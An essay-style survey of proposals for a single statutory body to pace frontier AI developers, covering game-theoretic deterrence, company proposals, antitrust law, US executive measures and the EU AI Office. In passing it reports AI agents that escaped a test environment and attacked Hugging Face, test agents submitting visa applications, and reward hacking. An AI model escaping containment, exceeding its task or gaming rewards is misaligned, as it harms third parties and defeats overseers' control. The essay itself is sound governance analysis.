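# Single statutory bodies that direct a shared plan across several AI developers

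## What a single directing body is and why it is proposed for AI

A single directing body is a public organisation that makes one plan for several other organisations and can order each of them to follow it. Governments have created such bodies to rebuild docklands, run a metropolitan region, recover from an earthquake and clean up nuclear sites. The idea is relevant to artificial intelligence because a few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models, and in late 2026 the heads of several of them asked for common limits on how fast they advance.

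A single directing body has four defining features. It is statutory, meaning that an act of the legislature creates it and sets its duties and powers. It writes a shared plan, a document that sets out what each organisation must do, and when, towards a common aim. It can issue directions, which are legally binding instructions to a named organisation or a class of organisations. It is also accountable for how it uses these powers to a minister, the legislature, the courts or, usually, some combination of them. The current AI bodies in Washington and Brussels each lack at least one of these features.

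A conventional regulator is one of several more familiar institutions that resemble a single directing body. It also has a statute and binding powers, but it considers each firm's case separately. Much of the writing on frontier AI assumes this model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a regime in which each developer submits a structured case that a planned training run is acceptably safe, and a regulator may in time approve or refuse the run, much as regulators now do for rocket launches. Such a regulator could properly refuse one company's run and approve a rival's by judging each on its own merits, whereas a body with a shared plan also has to consider the combined effect of the two decisions.

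A directing body takes only certain decisions away from AI companies, which stay in private hands and compete for customers. An advisory council has less power because nobody has to follow its plan. Much the same is true of industry standards bodies. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, publishes technical guidance on matters such as how to measure the help a model gives to novices in a simulated biological-weapons task, but members can legally ignore it. A nationalised laboratory removes the need for coordination by removing the separate developers. Under Belfield's most ambitious option, which comes close to nationalisation, a US-led partnership of governments and companies would gather frontier training runs into shared, heavily secured facilities.

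### Who can overrule whom

In a hypothetical case, a legislature creates an AI authority and a minister appoints its head. The authority's plan bars frontier developers from releasing a model until it has gone through a common test of whether it can help with biological weapons. One company schedules a release with the test half done, and the authority directs it to hold the release. The authority has then overridden a directed organisation, meaning that its decision replaces the company's. If the authority also has a step-in power, it can run the test itself when the company refuses to.

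Suppose the minister then decides that the delay will let a foreign rival take the market, and overrides the body by using a power in the act to cancel its direction. An act can give the body power to override companies, the minister power to override the body, or both, so a body with great power over companies may have very little protection from its minister. That protection also depends on who can appoint and dismiss the head. A minister with both powers may never need the formal override, because an informal request will be enough.

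The company can itself seek judicial review. A court would examine whether the act gave the authority power to issue this direction, and whether the authority followed a fair procedure, for example by hearing the company first. It would not ordinarily decide whether the test was a good one, so judicial review does rather little to stop an authority from using its powers unwisely.

### What the plan could contain

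Common tests are the natural starting point, because most other rules depend on their results. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues for coordinated evaluations that produce comparable and reviewable evidence, and for coordinated checks that developers keep their safety commitments. Its assessment of 24 countries found most of them fairly well supplied with institutions and weaker on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. (The assessment used public information only, so a country with classified arrangements would look less prepared than it is.)

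Release would depend on test results. In Belfield's version, a regulator that finds the results inadequate could require more tests, further safeguards or additional training before it allows deployment. For security, Belfield points to a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. As of 2024, no company had reached the third level, at which a developer can probably keep out criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders.

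*AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an unreleased OpenAI model, escaped a test environment. Hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then decided for itself what to pause. A shared plan for incident response could settle beforehand who must be told, how quickly, and who may order a shutdown.

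Limits on capability growth are the hardest item to write down. California's governor has recommended a package that includes emergency shutdown orders, permanent oversight by independent evaluators, and a legal power to cap the computing capacity a company uses for AI research done by AI. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, calls the package much stronger than anything a government had proposed before. None of it is law, and the legislature does not return until 7 December.

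Any cap of this kind needs a definition of what it limits. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements: restricting the activity must slow progress, companies must not be able to escape the cap by relabelling their work, and reasonable experts must mostly agree on how to classify a case. They note that counting everything a company does would meet all three but would leave no computing capacity free for safety research. They prefer a narrower definition that errs towards counting too much. Even then, someone would have to keep ruling on borderline cases, and companies would have strong reasons to dispute the rulings.

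Simple numerical thresholds avoid that labour, but they go out of date. Belfield reported in 2024 that 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps used in training) had emerged as the standard trigger for extra scrutiny. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. An act with that number fixed in its text would miss most of a leading developer's recent products. This seems to me the best counterexample to fixed rules, because a standing body can revise its plan, while only the legislature can change a figure in an act.

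### The coordination problem

Developers that want to slow down might not do so, even though in principle they could. A simple game with two developers, A and B, shows why. Each chooses to wait (hold back until safety work catches up) or to race. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by waiting. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by waiting. Racing is better for A whatever B does, which game theorists call a dominant choice. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited.

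A public body could fine any developer that races. If the fine is F, in the same units as the payoffs, and p is the probability that the body detects the racing and imposes the fine, then racing yields an average of 4 − pF against a developer that waits and 2 − pF against one that races. Waiting still yields 3 and 1, respectively, so it is the better choice in both cases exactly when pF > 1.

With F = 2, the body has to catch racing more than half the time to deter it. At p = 0.75, the expected fine is 1.5, so racing brings 2.5 if the other developer waits and 0.5 if it races, and both developers wait. At p = 0.4, the expected fine is 0.8, so racing brings 3.2 or 1.2, and both developers race and accept the risk of a fine. p is probably harder to raise than F, since a company can train a model and use it internally for months before outsiders hear of it. If p were 0.1, F would have to exceed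 10, which is two and a half times what a lone racer stands to win.

Developers' staff describe something like this game. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that more than 1,200 workers at the leading companies asked Washington in July 2026 to help build a slowdown plan. A statement from laboratory staff that month acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. But companies sometimes delay work on their own, which the game in its simplest form does not predict. Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September and that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

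The payoff most open to dispute is the 4 for a developer that races alone. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thinks developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour, because customers will never buy a dangerous product. If he is right, racing alone might bring only 2.5. Waiting would then be the best response to a rival that waits, and each developer would need only confidence that the other was waiting too. An inspector could provide that confidence by publishing the facts, without any power to fine. The case for directions rests on the belief that developers would still be tempted to race even if they could all see what the others were doing.

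A rival outside the body's jurisdiction makes things worse. Treat the two regulated developers as one side and let them play the same game against a foreign developer that the body cannot fine. The foreign developer races, since racing is still dominant for it. At F = 2 and p = 0.75 the regulated side gets 0.5 by racing and 1 by waiting, so it waits, and the foreigner collects 4. With no body at all, both sides would have raced for 2 each. The fine has worked perfectly and left the regulated companies worse off. (The payoffs count only what developers gain. A government that also counts the danger to the public might still accept the bargain.)

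That result assumes that the foreign rival starts level, and there is reason to doubt that assumption. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans closely. If American companies held new models back for six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of models to learn from. According to the same analysis, restrictions on computing capacity would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. In the game, a directing body benefits the regulated side if waiting brings it more than the 2 it would get from an open race. It is unclear whether anyone in Washington would agree that this condition holds. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people there how large a lead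 would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

### The companies' own proposals

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to Holland & Knight's summary, he wanted independent evaluators inside each company with access like an employee's, then common standards and development limits among companies in democracies, and eventually an agreement that included non-democratic governments. The evaluators would raise p, and a company can admit them without asking its rivals, as Anthropic promised to do, but the common limits need every company to take part.

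On 30 November, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, described the form of such limits in more detail. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and a rule that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive capability threshold. Altman and Brockman complain of making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". They give no figure for the first limit and don't say who would enforce the limits. They accept that applying the standards will take judgment, but don't say who should exercise it.

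Their preferred yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), one averages the model's surprise at each token given those before it:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

L is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and perplexity is e<sup>L</sup>. Lower values are better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives an L of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. If the logarithms are natural, GPT-3.5 was about as uncertain as someone guessing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. A model at about 0.76 (2.1 tokens) began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know which ones. Developers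 would commit not to cross a common limit until they could monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard.

Pachocki concedes that the measure has several weaknesses. Developers use different test data, the measure does not correspond to any practical task, nobody knows the lowest attainable score, and it misses progress made after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI also took its figures from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot easily reproduce them. A public authority could avoid this problem by running its own confidential test set on every developer's models.

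Four days later Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, offered to collaborate, published Anthropic's own loss curve, and argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well, can raise ability a great deal and leave the loss where it was. IT之家 gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests:

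| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan adds that developers could game the measure once it became a target, and that capping only pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can train a model to maximise scores or pursue the wrong goals. Kaplan would combine capability tests after training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research, outside auditors working on site, and a delay before a company uses a new model internally to build the next one.

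The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Pachocki had already admitted that reasoning gains do not show up in perplexity, and OpenAI wants perplexity used alongside other measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also thinks it is a good candidate for one of several measures. But somebody has to decide what happens when the measures conflict, and neither company says who should.

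### Why the companies cannot simply agree

Competition law is an obstacle to a private bargain. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of many collaborations under the rule of reason, but they condemn a naked restriction of output outright, whatever its motive. Holland & Knight warn that a court could see a pacing agreement as such a restriction, and that a safety justification would then be unlikely to save it. Existing statutory protections for joint research would cover only part of such an agreement. Companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable, but they would then give up the promise to wait, which is the purpose of the bargain in the game.

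Not all lawyers read the law this way. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and favour competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge replies, in effect, that competition economists look first at whether output falls. Clubic, which reports both views, also recalls a European case in which carmakers cooperated on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. The case is an awkward precedent for letting competitors settle safety standards in private, because the carmakers used their cooperation to limit improvements beyond the legal minimum.

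AI developers already face this risk in court. On 18 September, four paying subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California over an alleged agreement to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’*, the plaintiffs accept that a company may choose to slow down on its own but object to rivals agreeing to do so. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint draws on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. A court may well find that sympathetic public statements do not amount to an agreement.

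Congress could grant an antitrust exemption, but most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one. They would have welcomed guidance from the enforcement agencies instead. One expert preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the developers had already shown that their incentives do not protect the public.

A statutory body offers a way around this difficulty, because a developer that holds back a model on a public authority's orders has, on the face of it, made no agreement with its rivals. The protection would probably cover only what the statute covers, so companies that met privately to settle the terms before the authority adopted its plan could still be taken to court. A statute also would not resolve the complaint of the French developer Mistral, which accuses some incumbents of pushing for regulation "designed to favour them over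 competitors". For now, the large American developers are under no such orders. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that several AI bills and discussion drafts are circulating in Congress, and that the accord the companies signed with the White House in September is voluntary.

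## The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The one-page September accord is the closest thing the United States has to a common plan for its frontier developers. President Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of six companies: Anthropic (Dario Amodei), OpenAI (Greg Brockman), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), xAI (Elon Musk) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang), according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Musk's AI company is part of SpaceX, which the White House now lists among the signatories. The accord's title, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", follows an order Trump issued the same day telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

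Each company makes four commitments. It will run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, with particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats. An internal team will check that the controls work, and an independent external auditor will also assess them. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the wording at length. None of the four commitments requires the company to send the auditor's findings to the government or the public.

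The accord is therefore more a set of parallel promises than a shared plan. Each company designs its own controls, so two companies could comply fully while holding their models to quite different standards. NDTV Profit points out that the text does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. The only joint element is an agreement to meet regularly and set standards and best practices.

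The four commitments also put no limit on training or release, which probably made the accord easier to sign. In the game between two developers, a competent auditor might raise p, the chance that somebody detects racing. But the accord has no penalties, so F is zero and the expected penalty, pF, stays at zero however high p is. Better detection alone therefore cannot make waiting the better choice.

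Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. House Speaker Mike Johnson described it more modestly as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism and that Trump still opposes federal legislation, although the accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law. A public promise by the leaders of six companies has some value, because a company that abandoned it would have to explain itself to its customers and staff, but it does not have courts to enforce it as a constitution does.

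### A task force without a statute

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force on AI, in a social media post. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, he had told reporters after the accord meeting that he would name an "AI czar" within three or four days. He chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to chair the force. Clayton is a corporate lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, from 2017 to 2020 and later served as a federal prosecutor in New York. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) notes that he is neither an AI researcher nor a technology executive.

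This is a very pure form of ministerial appointment. A Senate committee had questioned Clayton in July about the intelligence post, but the task force chair is not a statutory office, so the Senate had no vote on it and no law protects its holder from dismissal. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

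The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this started a 120-day period. That period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force's main task is to report to the president on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that the charter proposes examining whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards. On 30 September, before he was appointed, Clayton rejected a pause in developing more advanced models, according to Asianet Newsable.

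At its first meeting, the task force asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a study of AI risks and set up three committees: Michael's on reporting and response, Kupor's on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, took charge of a working group on carrying out the accord. The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

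The task force appears to have no power of its own to direct a company, though its members have powers through their other jobs. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The task force can therefore coordinate the agencies that enforce existing law, but those agencies could act only if that law were broken.

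Officials can also tell a company informally what to do. Between May and August 2026, AI agents that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Clayton said that the government "immediately told Anthropic" to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a repeat, according to MeriTalk (2026). He cited no legal power for the instruction. Anthropic had good reasons to cooperate anyway, but such instructions work best when the company already wants the problem solved.

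### The December milestones

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force's leaders met the six companies and agreed some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out the White House's list:

| What each company should have | By |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
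| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Its own minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

The dates are progress because outsiders can now check whether a company has an auditor by New Year, but they measure activity more than safety. Stan observes that auditors have no set date to finish their work, so a company could meet every deadline before an auditor had examined a single model. The commitment to a board review is weaker still, since the companies only "aim" to hold one. The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) says companies "must" hold it, which is stronger than the White House's wording.

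The accord is voluntary, so if a company misses one of these dates, the government cannot use the accord to fine it, suspend its models or ask a court to order compliance. General law might still apply to what the company says about its performance. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, so a developer would be taking a legal risk if it advertised an external audit it had never commissioned, but probably not if it admitted it was running three weeks late.

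The signatories also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). This gives them an organization to host the shared standards, but it doesn't make the standards binding. It also does little to reduce the companies' antitrust risk. Ferguson's agency, which enforces competition law, may well be lenient about meetings that the White House requested, but private plaintiffs, like the subscribers who sued in September, can sue without the agency's permission. The accord gives the companies no statutory protection against such a suit.

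### The June export controls

The government had used much stronger powers three months before the accord. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would share their most capable models with the government. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) says the government would have access for up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, explains that a licensing scheme would have needed either an existing statutory power, which the order did not invoke, or a new act of Congress.

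Ten days later the Commerce Department did invoke an existing statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before it gave any foreign person access to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another American company reportedly prompted the letter by telling senior officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other AI models.

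The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. On 30 June Commerce withdrew all the controls, and by 1 July Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

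Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control semiconductor sales to China. A ban on access by every foreign national anywhere was unprecedented. The letter was in effect a direction, but it was not based on any published plan.

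Its legal basis was open to challenge. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests at least some legislators thought it lacked that authority. Commerce also relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, to restrict people from everywhere else. But the firm accepts that Commerce's concern about foreign military intelligence had some basis in the public record, given what the models could reportedly do.

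### Licensing in practice

On the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI confirmed that it would release its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of government-vetted organisations. It had received a request, not an order. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company acted under pressure from the administration and said that such a process should not become the long-term default. A competitor had just lost its two best products for two weeks, so OpenAI had good reason to comply.

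Critics from quite different political camps concluded that Washington now had a de facto licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June order set up an involuntary preapproval regime while claiming to establish voluntary testing, and cites the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the later framework voluntary in name only. The critics reason that a developer that can lose a model the week after launch will seek approval before launch, even if the law does not require it.

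The administration says that the framework is voluntary and that the June action dealt with a specific security risk. Lutnick announced that the controls were being withdrawn after the Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export control unit, evaluated the risk of diversion the models posed at the time, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

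The critics have the stronger argument about Anthropic and OpenAI, because both changed a release to satisfy the government. But an ordinary licensing system publishes its criteria, applies to every company in a defined class and gives reasons for a refusal. The June interventions did none of these things. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, and suggests that the real motive was the administration's long feud with Anthropic over military use of its models. The government treated OpenAI similarly two weeks later, so retaliation is less likely to be the whole explanation, though that remains possible.

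Commerce could make the system more regular without a new statute, if its reading of the existing one survives in court. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control in an existing category for newly restricted items. Every developer would then know which models needed a licence. The control would still cover only exports and foreign access, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it in the United States with American staff.

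### The NSA's request about cryptography

In early December the government again tried a request, when the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026) attributes this account to The New York Times. The companies had themselves told the government about weaknesses their models had found. At the meeting on 3 December, officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Standard (2026).

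The companies answered publicly on 5 December with their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They announced no pause, and so did not publicly accept the central request, though either company may have slowed some of the work privately.

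Neither request had legal force, so the law is unlikely to explain why OpenAI responded differently in June. A staged release is a limited concession, and it offered OpenAI a route to the wider release it wanted, whereas an open-ended research pause offers a company very little. There is also a respectable case against the pause. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. A statutory body could have heard that argument, made a decision and bound every developer to it. Without one, each company decides for itself, and a developer that the NSA did not approach may not learn of the request until it is in the news.

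### Accountability

Trump posted the accord online, and the White House published the December milestones on X, but much else is private. The government did not publish its June letter to Anthropic when it sent it, and details of the task force's charter came out through press reports. In early August officials met the leading companies and settled the framework that Executive Order 14409 had called for, then kept it private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about this. Their objection was reasonable, because a company that was not at the meetings cannot easily prepare for tests it has not seen. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) called for publication, arguing that Congress needed the framework to write its own rules. The administration was still refusing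 in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Congress can demand more information than it has received by calling officials to testify, as one committee did with Kessler, or by issuing subpoenas for documents. The White House could resist by claiming that advice to the president is confidential, and such disputes can last longer than the task force's 120 days. The group's report goes to Trump and Wiles, and no statute requires them to pass it on. According to Hindustan Times, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authorisation. Her party takes control of both houses in January, and several bills would put powers over developers into statute.

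A company has little to challenge in court while the government relies on the accord, because a voluntary commitment takes away no legal right. An export-control letter gives it more to challenge. Legion LegalTech, a customer that had used Fable 5 and had staff in Canada, sued in June to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company filed on a Tuesday, one week before Commerce withdrew the controls. A judge would have had to act very quickly to give it any practical help. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts decisions under it from much of the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies, which pushes challengers towards harder arguments about the limits of the statute or the Constitution.

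Those arguments can succeed. In February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over military use of its models. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that on 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful and that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights. She also found that officials had shown no urgency that would justify acting before giving Anthropic a fair chance to respond. The ruling is a warning to any official who wants to use national security powers as a substitute for regulation. But it came about six months after the designation, whereas the June controls lasted less than three weeks.

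A new president could undo nearly all of this in a day, without asking Congress, by revoking Executive Order 14409, letting the accord lapse and disbanding whatever remained of the task force. Klare (2026) recalls in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that Trump signed an order soon after taking office in January 2025 telling officials to end his predecessor's measures on advanced AI. The Export Control Reform Act would remain in force, so the government could still send another letter like the one of 12 June, unless a court or Congress had narrowed that power by then.

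## The European AI Office

The European Union set out its powers over AI developers in a statute, the AI Act, adopted in 2024. The act applies directly in all 27 member states. Nobody can cancel those powers in a day, because changing the act takes a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit. The Commission's AI Office enforces the act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. The office is the closest existing equivalent to a single body directing AI developers, although it cannot set a pace for them.

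The Office is a function of the Commission, not a separate organisation, and any reference to it in the act counts as a reference to the Commission, according to the definition reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission appoints the head of the Office, as it does its other senior officials. The head works under a director-general, who answers to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. The 27 commissioners make formal decisions together and can do so by majority vote, but they delegate many decisions to individual commissioners and officials. Virkkunen and the other commissioners can therefore tell the Office what to do, and the act gives its head no protected term.

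The Office's directions are the commissioners' own, so they need no formal power to override it. National governments have less influence over individual cases. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. The Office has to consult or inform the AI Board, where each member state has a representative, but the Board cannot veto measures against a general-purpose model.

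### Four powers over developers

The act places its duties on the "provider" of a model, usually the company that developed it. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), these risks include cyberattacks, models that escape human control, damage to fundamental rights, harmful manipulation of people, and nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological incidents.

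The act presumes that a model carries such "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the figure Belfield reported. The Commission can change that threshold without a new act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lets either of those institutions block such a change within three months or revoke the Commission's power to make one.

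Asking for information is the mildest of the Commission's powers. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect or incomplete answers, according to *Article 91* in the European Commission's online edition of the current act.

If the documents do not settle whether a provider is complying, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model after consulting the Board. *Article 92* also allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to do this and to demand access to the model and its source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows that access to include the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the computers that host it, and everything the provider's own employees can reach. Amodei proposed giving evaluators similar access as a voluntary step, but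 a provider that refuses the Commission can be fined. The Commission can also make the provider turn off logging of the testers' activity, which makes it harder for a company to learn the test and prepare for it.

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may "request" a provider to meet its basic duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The request is in substance a direction, because the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. Oddly, the article requires more evidence for the milder step. The Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but it can request a withdrawal whenever that is necessary and appropriate. A court would probably want at least as much evidence for the harsher measure.

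The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. A company that turned over €20 billion last year would pay at most €600 million, so if it expected to earn €1 billion by keeping a forbidden model on sale, it would still gain €400 million after paying the maximum fine. Because the cap is based on the previous year's turnover, a developer whose turnover has tripled since then would pay at most 1% of its current turnover under the 3% limit.

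The Commission could presumably fine the company again if it carried on, and few companies would want an open dispute with the authority that controls access to the European market. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) cites Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a one-time penalty.

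The July amendments left these four powers unchanged, but they gave the Office much more authority over AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a developer's own chatbot. For those systems, the Office can enter and seal business premises in the EU, copy records and impose daily penalties until a company complies. It has no equivalent powers over the underlying model, although inspectors would find little frontier training in Europe anyway. Parliament had backed the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

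All of these powers depend on a connection with the European market. The Commission can have a model taken off sale in the EU, but it cannot stop the company from training a successor in California. The act probably does not cover a model that a developer uses only inside its American offices. A company could therefore obey every European order and still race its competitors to develop more capable models.

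### The Code of Practice as a partial plan

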